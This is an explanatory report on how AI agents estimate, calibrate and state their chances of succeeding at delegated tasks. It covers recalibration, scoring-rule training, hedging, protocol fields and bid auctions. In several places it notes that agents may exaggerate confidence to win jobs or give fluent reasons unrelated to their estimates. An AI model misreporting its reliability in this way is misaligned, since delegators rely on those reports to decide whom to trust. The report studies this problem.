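A probe is a small classifier that predicts success from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. It needs access to those activations and past attempts labelled as successes or failures, but takes very little compute to run. The probe that Damani and colleagues fitted reached an AUROC of only 0.55. A second copy of the model, trained to judge the first one's answers, reached 0.66 with an ECE of 0.07, but this required training and running two large models. On six sets of questions that were not used to train either, the probe's ECE was 0.38 and the second model's was 0.24. Labels are less reliable on long tasks because every step of a failed run is labelled "failure", including the good ones. Failed runs also tend to be longer, so a probe may learn to recognise late steps instead of signs of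 failure.

An agent's success can also be estimated from its record on similar tasks, which requires no access to the model. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models, and using the agent's overall success rate as the estimate for every task gave better Brier scores than any of the models' estimates. But a single rate doesn't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones within a group, and narrower groups contain fewer tasks, so their success rates are less precise. If an agent succeeds at half of all database repairs, its success rate over 20 repairs will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. The record also grows slowly when tasks are long, and a new version of the model makes it partly out of date.

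### Correcting the number from outside

Recalibration combines the stated number with the record. The usual formula, known as Platt scaling, takes the agent's probability p and returns

```
p' = sigmoid(a · logit(p) + b)
```

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) converts a probability into log odds, and the sigmoid function converts log odds back. The delegator picks the a and b that best fit the agent's past results. Changing b moves all the estimates up or down. Values of a above 1 spread the estimates apart, and values between 0 and 1 pull them together.

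GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing its finished patches, gave them an average chance of 0.73 when 35% of them worked. With a = 1, the shift that maps 0.73 to 0.35 also tells the engineer how to read a 0.90:

```
logit(0.73) = 0.99,   logit(0.35) = −0.62
b = −0.62 − 0.99 = −1.61
logit(0.90) = 2.20,   sigmoid(2.20 − 1.61) = 0.64
```

The correction divides the odds by five, so 9 to 1 becomes 9 to 5. The example treats the average as if it were one estimate. A proper fit uses each task's estimate and outcome, because averaging the corrected estimates gives a different result from correcting the average.

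Agent D succeeds 80% of the time when it states 0.9, but only 20% of the time when it states 0.7. Correcting its estimates requires stretching their log-odds (a = 2.05) as well as shifting them (b = −3.13).

For any positive a, a higher p gives a higher p', and equal values stay equal. The correction therefore keeps the tasks in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged, at 0.8 for D and 0.5 for A. For the engineer, applying the correction is equivalent to moving her threshold. If she accepts jobs with a corrected chance of success above 0.6, then under the GPT correction she accepts whenever the agent states more than 0.88. The order between different agents or kinds of task can change only if she fits separate formulas for them, which matters once agents bid against each other.

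The fitted b depends on the success rate of the tasks used to fit it. Suppose the engineer fits b on hard repairs and then sends the agent easier ones, where it succeeds 70% of the time but still states 0.73. That estimate is almost right, but the correction lowers it to 0.35, half of what it should be. A correction can work for new tasks if the agent's own estimates change with difficulty, but the models that Suvarna and colleagues tested lowered theirs too little on harder tasks.

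Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with small open models answering trivia questions. A program outside the model recalibrated P(True) and let an answer through only if the result exceeded a threshold. When the recalibration formula was fitted on questions from the same mix as the test questions, this method scored clearly better at a threshold of 0.5 than telling the model that it could reply "I abstain". When the formula was fitted on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and applied to another, PopQA, the method scored worse than that instruction at a threshold of 0.75.

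### What ordinary training rewards

Developers have to change the model to improve the ranking as well, but the way they usually score models may make the ranking worse.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks reward guessing when a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p on average, so abstaining is never the best choice, however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded this way, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where a patch either passes its tests or doesn't. A developer who optimises a model for such scores will get one that guesses. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

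The argument explains why an agent would attempt every job, but not why it would put its chances at 90%, since these benchmarks ignore any probability the model states. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about guessing but lists other causes of overconfidence, including training on human ratings, which can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. If such training causes much of the overconfidence, new benchmark rules will not remove it.

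The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to print a threshold t in the instructions of existing benchmarks and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays if

```
p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0,   that is, if   p > t
```

This is the engineer's rule for accepting a job, with a gain of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t). At a threshold of t = 0.5 a mistake loses one point, and at t = 0.9 it loses nine. They want the threshold stated in the instructions because a single model can then be the best at every threshold. A hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be as cautious as that penalty requires.

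Models may not be able to follow such an instruction. Moon gave 12 versions of four open models, with three to eight billion parameters, a variant that awards t points for abstaining. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But the models still ignored the threshold. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

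Poor self-knowledge is only part of the explanation. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

This counts against putting a threshold in the prompt of a small model that has never trained under such a rule, but it is weaker evidence against the proposal itself, which is meant to change what developers train for. Larger models also respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai's group abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored below a policy of always abstaining. Training on the rule has had mixed results so far. A 7-billion-parameter model that Moon trained at two thresholds did not follow other thresholds consistently. A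 version trained at four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test fixed in advance, mainly because its choices often differed from the rule it had trained on.

### Paying for an accurate number

Damani and colleagues reward the stated probability directly. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, reasons about how sure it is and then states a confidence q. The reward adds a Brier penalty to the usual point for a correct answer. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one,

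```
reward = y − (q − y)²
```

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The first term is worth p on average. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as derived earlier, so

```
expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)
                = p² − (q − p)²
```

The model's expected score is highest when the confidence it states, q, equals its chance of being right, p. That expected score is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with an even chance of being right has an expected score of 0.25 if it states 0.5 and 0.16 if it states 0.8.

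Both halves of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could answer a hard question with deliberate nonsense, state a confidence of zero and receive a perfect score. Under the combined reward, nonsense earns 0, which is never more than the p² expected from an honest answer. The weights also matter. If the penalty counted double, the expected reward for an honest answer would be 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so nonsense would again be the better choice on hard questions. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, cannot replace the Brier penalty. With the logarithmic score, an honest model's expected reward is negative whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

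This reward is closely related to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Multiplying their points by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, changes no decision and means that a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. A model with confidence q should answer at every threshold below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it scores q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. The reward that Damani and colleagues use is exactly double this, at 2q − q² and −q². Training on it therefore amounts to testing the model at every threshold at once, except that the model only has to state q. Whoever uses the answer can then compare q with the threshold, which Moon's models could not do.

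Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, which made some questions much harder than others. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
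|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

A model that claimed to be 100% sure of everything would get the results in the second row. Its overconfidence would equal its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other sets, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Rewarding only correct answers seems to have removed almost all the information from the model's stated confidence.

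With the Brier penalty, the model's confidence became informative and its accuracy barely fell. An ECE of 0.03 makes it easy to overrate how informative the confidence is, because a model that gave 62% to every HotpotQA question would have an ECE of zero. That model would have a Brier score of about 0.24, and the trained model scored 0.21. The trained model's AUROC, 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on datasets it had not trained on, is better evidence that it learned something about individual questions. On the datasets it had not trained on, its probabilities were still off by 21 points on average, an error that Damani and colleagues call high.

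The new reward's benefit was less clear in a second run, on mathematics problems. ECE fell from 0.26 with the ordinary reward to 0.10 with the new one, but a separate model trained to judge the answers matched that ECE and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On other subjects, the separate model did not rank answers better.

Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty accounts for little of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues asked the HotpotQA model trained only on correct answers to do so, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip this reasoning, its ECE was still 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

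### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara extended this idea from single answers to agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that can take dozens of actions. The agent, again Qwen2.5-7B, stated at every step its probability of completing the whole task. In each round of training, it attempted four tasks six times each. Each probability c that it stated during an attempt earned 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A separate term rewarded finishing the task. Hathidara compared four variants of this reward with a control that rewarded only writing the probability in the right format.

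Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to about 0.05. As Hathidara warns, much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. It completed about a fifth of its tasks, and because failed attempts ran longer, only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. An agent that stated a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

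This objection doesn't apply to AUROC, but differences between tasks and between early and late steps can inflate it. For example, an agent might succeed on nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task, stating 0.9 throughout the first task and 0.1 throughout the second. Its AUROC over the 20 attempts is 0.90, although its estimates don't help predict which attempts at either task will succeed. Differences between steps can have the same effect. If successful runs last ten steps and failed runs last 50, an agent that starts every run at the same confidence and lowers it by one percentage point per step has an AUROC of 0.90 over all steps, because most steps of failed runs come after step ten. Its confidence depends only on the step number, not on the task or how the attempt is going.

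In ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted success better than the agent's confidence did before training, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.74 over all steps. It also matched or beat the confidence of every trained agent. Hathidara therefore also looked at only the first three steps, where the step number doesn't help, and separated comparisons between tasks from comparisons between attempts at the same task.

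| AUROC in the first three steps | Before training | After training, four variants |
|---|---|---|
| All steps compared with each other | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The values in the first row rose significantly for all four variants but not for the control. In the second row, only one variant's gain was significant. No variant met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance, which was better discrimination between attempts at the same task. This comparison is imprecise because it can use only the 7 to 13 tasks on which both the trained and the untrained agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

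Training made the agent recognise difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, after the agent chose an action but before it saw the effect, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. This happens because, when all six attempts at a task fail, the agent earns more reward for stating lower estimates at every step, including the first. It therefore learns to associate the task's description with failure.

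The training did not help a delegator who could wait for three steps. Attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 36% before training and 35% to 36% after it, because the untrained agent already sorted tasks well once it had seen some results. The training was more helpful to someone using the agent's confidence at a single step to decide whether to stop a run in progress. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

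In TextWorld, a second simulation, training did seem to help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. Hathidara could not determine whether this was because of the calibration reward or because the agent had become more consistent about writing a number. A model twice the size improved slightly in ALFWorld, but this could be chance.

Using a scoring rule mattered more than which one was used. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Hathidara tried six rewards on recorded runs, some of them proper scoring rules and some not. All six reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a reward for confidence. But AUROC does not measure calibration, so it would not show the harm done by an improper rule that rewards exaggeration.

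In other 2026 work, Xuan and colleagues trained tool-using agents with a reward for both accuracy and calibration. They found that web search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers. They report that the improvement from training carried over from a local search environment to the noisier web and to mathematics. Like Damani and colleagues, they train the agent to estimate whether its current answer is correct. Hathidara argues that this target does not suit long tasks, where several different actions may be equally right at any step and only the outcome can be clearly judged. But the outcome is a coarse signal for judging an attempt in progress. An agent can learn to spot a failing attempt only from tasks on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and the ALFWorld agent had few of those.

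## In what form should an agent state its uncertainty?

Suppose the agent bidding for the authentication repair has a trustworthy estimate of 0.65. It still has to convey that estimate to the engineer, or to a program that sorts bids for her. It can give the number, use a word such as "likely", explain what might go wrong, or fill in a record with fixed fields that software can read.

| Form | What it conveys | What it loses | Listener it suits |
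|---|---|---|---|
| A number ("65%") | How likely success is | Why the agent might fail, and what it counts as success | Anyone who compares bids or applies a threshold |
| A probability word ("likely") | A rough level | The difference between, say, 0.67 and 0.89 | A person who needs only a rough idea and knows the speaker's scale |
| A reason for doubt ("the error does not appear on the test machine") | What somebody could do about it | How much it lowers the chance of success | A person or agent able to help |
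| A structured record | All of the above, each in its own field | Whatever has no field | Software that handles many bids |

The number is the easiest form to act on. The engineer can compare 0.65 with her threshold of 0.6, and once she has a record of such numbers, she can score and recalibrate them. She can't do either with "likely" until somebody decides which probabilities the word covers.

### How people read probability words

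Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued that intelligence analysts should settle on a few expressions of probability and use them consistently. In his opening example, an officer describing reconnaissance photographs reports the length of a runway as a fact, calls the site "almost certainly" a military airfield, and adds that it is "possible" that the country will turn it into a strategic base. "Possible" is compatible with a chance of 5% or 60%, so the listener learns very little from it. According to a later editor's note, Kent's efforts to attach numbers to such judgments did not prevail. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a CIA survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

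Several organisations have since published scales that fix the meaning of each word, but the scales differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of them. "Likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% at NATO. A 95% chance is therefore "likely" on the IPCC's scale but above the range for "likely" on the other two.

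People often misinterpret the terms in a published probability scale. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments in which Budescu and colleagues asked people what the IPCC's terms meant. The answers matched the IPCC's table poorly, and showing people the table helped only slightly. The meanings people gave to different terms overlapped heavily, and some people ranked the terms in a different order from the table. Readers also took terms for high probabilities to mean lower ones than the IPCC intended, and terms for low probabilities to mean higher ones. If the speaker is overconfident, this error could by chance bring the reader closer to the truth.

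Professionals disagree about their own vocabulary too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. Forecast users' interpretations ranged from below 10% to 100%. The two groups' averages were close, so comparing only the averages would have hidden this disagreement. One suggested explanation is that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high. An agent that calls data loss "likely" could cause the same confusion, because the reader may not know whether it means that the loss is probable or that the risk is high enough to worry about.

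An agent could learn what each client means by words like "likely" if each client always used them the same way. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews that found each person fairly consistent in how they interpret such words. It also cites studies that dispute this, because a person's interpretation shifts with context and with how common the event seems.

Such differences can change the engineer's decision. With $400 to gain and $600 to lose, her expected profit is $1,000 × p − $600, which is $50 at the agent's estimate of 0.65. If the agent writes "likely" and she reads it as 0.5, she expects to lose $100 and turns down a job worth taking. Two programs that share a conversion table avoid this misunderstanding, but they have no reason to use words, since a word doesn't show where in its range the probability falls.

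### Do models hedge when they are unsure?

Words can also misstate uncertainty from the start, if the agent's choice of words has little to do with its confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a test for this. Researchers ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers contradict each other. If they rarely do, the model's intrinsic confidence is high. The researchers also rate how decisively the model words its answer, so "1961" is rated as more decisive than "I think he was born in 1961". The hedging is faithful if decisiveness rises and falls with intrinsic confidence from one assertion to the next.

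The resulting score gives equal weight to every level of intrinsic confidence, and 1 is perfect. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. If each assertion scores one minus the distance between its decisiveness and its intrinsic confidence, a model that never hedges would average 0.5, and a model that attached the same middling "perhaps" to every answer would average 0.75. So the best models do only somewhat better than they would by never hedging. The measure also has a weakness, since the constant "perhaps" scores well but doesn't help the listener tell a sure answer from a guess.

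*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compared hedges with the meaning that human readers gave them. Under default prompting, most models' hedges were poorly calibrated, and they improved only when the researchers explicitly asked for hedging or fine-tuned the models. The researchers used the average reader's interpretation as the meaning of each hedge. They acknowledge that this is a simplification because readers vary so much, and suggest treating the meaning as a spread of probabilities instead.

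Fine-tuning can tie a model's hedges to a measure of its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples a model's answers repeatedly, estimates its confidence in each assertion from how often the samples agree, and looks up a matching hedge in a fixed table. The table draws on a meta-analysis of how people translate such words into numbers. The method appends the hedge to the answer or has another model work it into the sentence, then uses the rewritten answers as training examples. The hedges in these examples match the estimated confidence by construction, but the trained model has to reproduce that match without repeated sampling, so its faithfulness needs to be tested.

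This kind of training addresses the gap between what an agent believes and what it says, and the table partly addresses the gap between what a speaker means and what a listener understands. The training doesn't make the agent's beliefs more accurate, and a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would learn to sound sure of it. These three works also concern assertions in answers, not forecasts about long tasks, which take much more work to check by sampling.

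### False precision

There are still reasonable arguments for using words. *Verbal probabilities* reports that many organisations and professionals, from intelligence agencies to doctors, prefer them because they convey vagueness and avoid false precision or an "illusion of rigor". An agent that states 0.65 seems to claim that it can tell 0.65 from 0.64, when its record might not even show that it can tell 0.65 from 0.5.

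The word "likely" doesn't tell the listener how imprecise the estimate is. An agent with four past jobs and an agent with 400 can both use it. A better way to avoid false precision is to round the number and state the strength of the evidence beside it. The United States government's Climate Science Special Report, which *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes, uses words to state likelihood and strength of evidence separately. It calls an increase in extreme high temperatures "virtually certain" and then adds "high confidence" in brackets. An agent can do the same with numbers, for example "65%, from 40 similar jobs".

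Imprecision also matters little to the engineer's decision unless she can find out more before she decides. Suppose she thinks the agent's true chance of success is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Accepting would lose $100 on average in the first case and gain $200 in the second, so she expects to gain $50, the same as with a firm 0.65. If she could learn which figure was right from a small trial job, she would accept only at 0.8 and her expected gain would rise to $100, so the trial would be worth up to $50 to her. She can't work that out from a word such as "likely", because she needs both the number and how imprecise it is.

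Words also benefit the speaker, and *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that people's preference for them may be strategic. If an agent says only "likely", nobody can calculate its Brier score, because it hasn't given a number. A fair compromise for human readers is to put the number next to the word, as in "likely (65%)", so that they don't have to look the word up in a conversion table.

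### Three kinds of doubt behind one percentage

A percentage, however carefully stated, doesn't reveal why the agent might fail. Suppose that users of the authentication service complain that it logs them out too early, and an agent puts its chance of fixing this at 0.5. Any of the following could explain the number:

- The agent doesn't know what the engineer wants. Sessions might be meant to last 30 minutes or until the user closes the browser, and the request fits both equally well.
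- The agent doubts its own ability. The cause is equally likely to be a wrong setting, which it can correct, or a timing error between two servers, which it can't.
- The environment involves chance. The repair has to go through an outside login provider's server, which rejects half of all updates at random.

To keep the example simple, each agent would be certain to succeed if not for the one problem. The engineer can answer a question, give the job to a specialist, or allow a second attempt without explaining what went wrong. The table shows the chance of success after each of these actions.

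| Source of the doubt | She answers a question | She hires a specialist | She allows a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent's ability | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance in the environment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A specialist who gets the same ambiguous request also has to guess. A second attempt doesn't help if the agent reads the request the same way again or still can't repair timing errors, but if the problem is an unreliable server, the update may go through the second time. The engineer who is told only "50%" can't tell which one of her three options would help.

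Delegation requires a finer division of uncertainty than the one statisticians usually make between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. An agent's doubts about the request and about its own ability are both epistemic, but only the engineer can clarify the request, and she may know nothing that would help with the repair.

Most real tasks involve several kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose the agent has a 0.8 chance of having understood the request, a 0.7 chance of being able to do the task if so, and a 0.9 chance that the server works. If these are independent, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50. A perfect specialist would raise that to 0.72, while an answer to one question about the request would raise it to 0.63. Since 0.63 is already above the engineer's threshold of 0.6, the agent may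 need only a minute of her time.

A stated reason for doubt is useful for the same purpose. In the dark-mode task that Kaddour and colleagues describe, a delegator who read the agent's reason could have looked up the name of the internal setting and passed it on. But she couldn't tell from the reason alone whether the problem lowered the chance of success by two percentage points or fifty. Models also write fluent explanations easily, so the reason an agent gives may not be what produced its estimate. One check is to remove the stated obstacle and see whether the estimate rises.

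### What a usable statement contains

Suppose that the engineer has now settled that sessions should last 30 minutes, and invites a bid. A weak one might read:

> This looks like a fairly simple bug. The agent can very likely fix it quickly.

The version for software might be just as weak:

```
{ "skill": "bug_fixing", "confidence": 0.9 }
```

A program can compare 0.9 with a threshold, but the record doesn't show whether 0.9 is the chance that the patch passes the tests, the chance that the users stop complaining, or the agent's success rate on bugs in general. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft technical standard for agent networks, calls a trust score with no defined meaning "operationally useless", because a system that receives it can't tell a properly computed value from one that somebody made up.

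A better statement for the same job would be:

> There is a 65% chance that the patch will pass the existing tests, keep users logged in for 30 minutes after their last action, and cause no new errors for seven days. The work should cost $8 to $20 and take 20 to 50 minutes, and each range has an 80% chance of containing the actual figure. The most likely cause of failure is a timing error between two servers, which the agent cannot reproduce on its test machine. A log from the live service would help. The 65% is based on 40 similar repairs since August, 26 of which met the same standard. The estimate expires on 14 October, or sooner if the login code or the agent's model changes.

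As a record, it could look like this:

```
{
  "success_if": ["existing tests pass",
                 "session lasts 30 min after last action",
                 "no new errors for 7 days"],
  "p_success": 0.65,
  "cost_usd_80pct": [8, 20],
  "minutes_80pct": [20, 50],
  "likeliest_failure": {
    "kind": "ability",
    "detail": "timing error between two servers",
    "would_help": "log from live service"
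  },
  "evidence": {
    "tasks": "similar repairs, same success standard",
    "since": "2026-08-01",
    "attempts": 40,
    "successes": 26,
    "model_version": "3.2"
  },
  "lapses": ["2026-10-14", "login code changes",
             "model version changes"]
}
```

The success criterion comes first because the probability can't be interpreted without it. The criterion also has to match the standard used to judge the earlier repairs. If those 26 repairs had been judged only by whether they passed their tests, and nobody had watched the service for a week afterwards, 65% would be too high for this job.

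The ranges for cost and time are also forecasts, and the engineer can check them the same way as a probability. Over many jobs, about 80% of actual costs should fall inside the stated ranges. The ranges should cover failed attempts, which ran longer than successful ones in Hathidara's experiments. If an agent quotes only the cost of a successful attempt, it understates the expected cost of the job.

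The "kind" field lets a program respond to the most likely cause of failure without interpreting the sentence beside it. The program can forward a doubt about the request to the engineer, look for another worker if the current one may lack the ability, or schedule a second attempt if the task may fail by chance.

The evidence shows how far to trust the 65%. With 26 successes in 40 attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 50% to 78%. The evidence also shows that the figure is an average over similar jobs. If something about this job leads the agent to adjust its estimate from 65%, it should state both figures and the reason, because the delegator may trust the record more than the adjustment.

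The estimate needs an end date because somebody may change the login code or the agent's model in the meantime.

Reading six sentences about every bid takes a person time, and for a ten-dollar job the information may not be worth it. She could read only the probability and the most likely failure and leave the rest to software, which can process the full record at almost no cost.

### What current protocols provide

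Two open protocols cover the kind of message that would carry such a record. Agents use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to find each other and hand over tasks, and programs use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to offer tools to language models. Neither protocol has a standard field for reliability.

An A2A agent advertises itself with an agent card. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, the card holds the agent's name, description, provider, version, network addresses, data formats, security requirements and skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description, keywords and sometimes example requests. It has no field for a success rate, the evidence behind that rate or an end date. The closest it comes is the reference's definition of skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", which gives no number. The provider can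 sign the card, but a signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, not that its claims are true.

Once a task exists, an A2A agent can mark it as needing more input or reject it because the agent can't or won't do it. These states let an agent act on its doubts without revealing how large they are. An agent that rejects any job with an estimated chance of success below 0.5 will accept one at 0.55. An engineer who requires at least 0.6 will never find out that she should have declined.

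MCP's description of a tool also has no reliability field. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the version dated 28 July 2026, lists a name, a title, a description, icons, input and output formats, and optional annotations. The same page in the previous version, *Tools* (2025), had no reliability field either. The annotations in the Model Context Protocol schema hold a title and four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. These hints help a delegator judge how much harm a failure could do, but not how probable it is. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

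Some MCP fields can look like a confidence level or an expiry date but mean something else. A piece of content can have a "priority" between 0 and 1, which measures its importance. A list of tools has a lifetime in milliseconds, which limits how long a client may keep its copy. A result also has an error flag, but if the flag is missing, the client treats the call as successful, so a fluent wrong answer looks the same as a correct one.

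Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes to fill the gap with a "probabilistic capability descriptor". In his example, an agent that summarises contract clauses advertises a reliability of about 0.91 and gives the name, size and date of the benchmark used to measure it. The agent also states that its accuracy falls on inputs beyond roughly 8,000 tokens, that the results came from version 3.2 of the underlying model, and that the claim is valid for thirty days. Changing the model invalidates the earlier evidence and requires a new evaluation.

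Mittal considers the evidence behind the figure the most important field, because an unreliable agent can easily copy a figure of 0.91 without any evidence. The size of the benchmark matters even when the agent is honest, because 0.91 has a standard error of about three percentage points on 100 test cases and about one on 1,000.

The paper is conceptual and has no experiments with real agents. Its one simulation uses reliabilities that Mittal chose and doesn't query a language model, so it illustrates his argument without testing it. He leaves a full definition of the fields to future work.

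He suggests placing the descriptor beside each skill on an A2A card and among the annotations of an MCP tool. The A2A project's documentation explains that extensions can convey additional structured information through the card, but they may not add fields to the protocol's core data structures. The descriptor would therefore have to go into the extension's own settings and refer to skills by their identifiers. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension built by the communications company Twilio that publishes an agent's response delay, another property the standard card lacks. In MCP, the free-form metadata attached to each tool may be a better place than the annotations, because the schema fixes the annotations' fields. *ERC-8004* instead keeps records of A2A agents' identity, reputation and validation in blockchain registries, outside the card.

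Mittal wants the smallest set of fields that can support a credible claim. He points to service-description languages of the 2000s, which required too much formality to catch on. Early experience with A2A supports his caution. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish an agent card, but only ten publish one that a standard-compliant program can read, and a longer form would create more opportunities for error.

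Even a complete descriptor covers a skill rather than a particular job. A delegator needs the descriptor to decide which agents to invite, and an estimate for her own task when the bids come in. A2A messages accept arbitrary metadata, so an agent can already attach a record like the one for the login repair to its bid, as long as the delegator's software can interpret the fields.

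## How should stated confidence be used to assign a task?

The engineer has to choose between the bids. Assume for now that each agent reports what it believes, although agents that gain from winning may exaggerate. Let V be the value of a finished job to her and c an agent's fee, which she pays whether or not the job succeeds. An agent with a chance of success p is worth pV − c to her on average. She should give the job to the agent with the highest pV − c, or to nobody if none is above zero.

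Suppose a job is worth $100 to the person assigning it, and agents X and Y each charge $20. X states a 0.9 chance of success and Y states 0.7. Taking these numbers at face value, she expects to make $70 with X and $50 with Y, so she picks X. But X succeeds at only half the jobs for which it states 0.9, while Y succeeds at 70% of those for which it states 0.7. She therefore makes $30 on average with X, when she could have made $50 with Y. If she had recalibrated both numbers using the agents' records, she would have lowered X's 0.9 to 0.5, kept Y's 0.7, and picked Y.

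An error in stated confidence does less harm when all the agents share it. If every bid were 0.2 too high, the same agent would still come first, and the person assigning the jobs would make mistakes only on jobs that she should have given to nobody. If some agents overstate more than others, she may also choose the wrong agent.

### Similar results, different confidence

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 software repairs in one attempt, then compared these estimates with the results. In the table, Brier skill is positive if a model's estimates had a better Brier score than always forecasting the overall success rate. The last column comes from a simulated auction.

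| Model | Stated | Solved | Brier skill | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +0.060 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +0.018 | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 | 22% |

The models' success rates differ by at most about five points, but their stated chances of success differ by up to 31. Most of the models were underconfident, unlike those that Kaddour and colleagues tested on harder repairs. In those tests, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro stated slightly higher chances than GPT-5.2 and Gemini did here, but solved far fewer repairs. Confidence seems to depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the work. The models in *MarketBench* had better tools than the prompt described, which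 may explain part of their underconfidence.

In the simulated auction, each model bid alone against a price ceiling drawn at random between $0 and $1. A failed repair cost it $2. Its bid was the lowest price at which it would break even by its own estimate:

```
bid = (running cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p
```

Leaving out the running cost, Gemini's average estimate gives a bid of $0.15 and GPT-5.2's gives $1.16, which is above any possible ceiling. Both should have bid $0.48, based on their true success rate. GPT-5.2's caution was the more expensive mistake, because it could do four in five of these repairs. GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per repair, while Gemini earned 30 cents.

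### Why the winning number tends to be too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy reports causes a further problem, even if no agent is overconfident on average. Suppose two agents each have a true chance of 0.6 and each reports 0.4 or 0.8 at random. The reports average 0.6, so they are unbiased. But the highest report is 0.4 only if both agents report 0.4, which happens a quarter of the time. On average the winning report is

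```
(1/4) × 0.4 + (3/4) × 0.8 = 0.7
```

The winner still succeeds 60% of the time. The winner's stated confidence rises to an average of 0.75 with three bidders and 0.79 with five. Economists call a related effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most.

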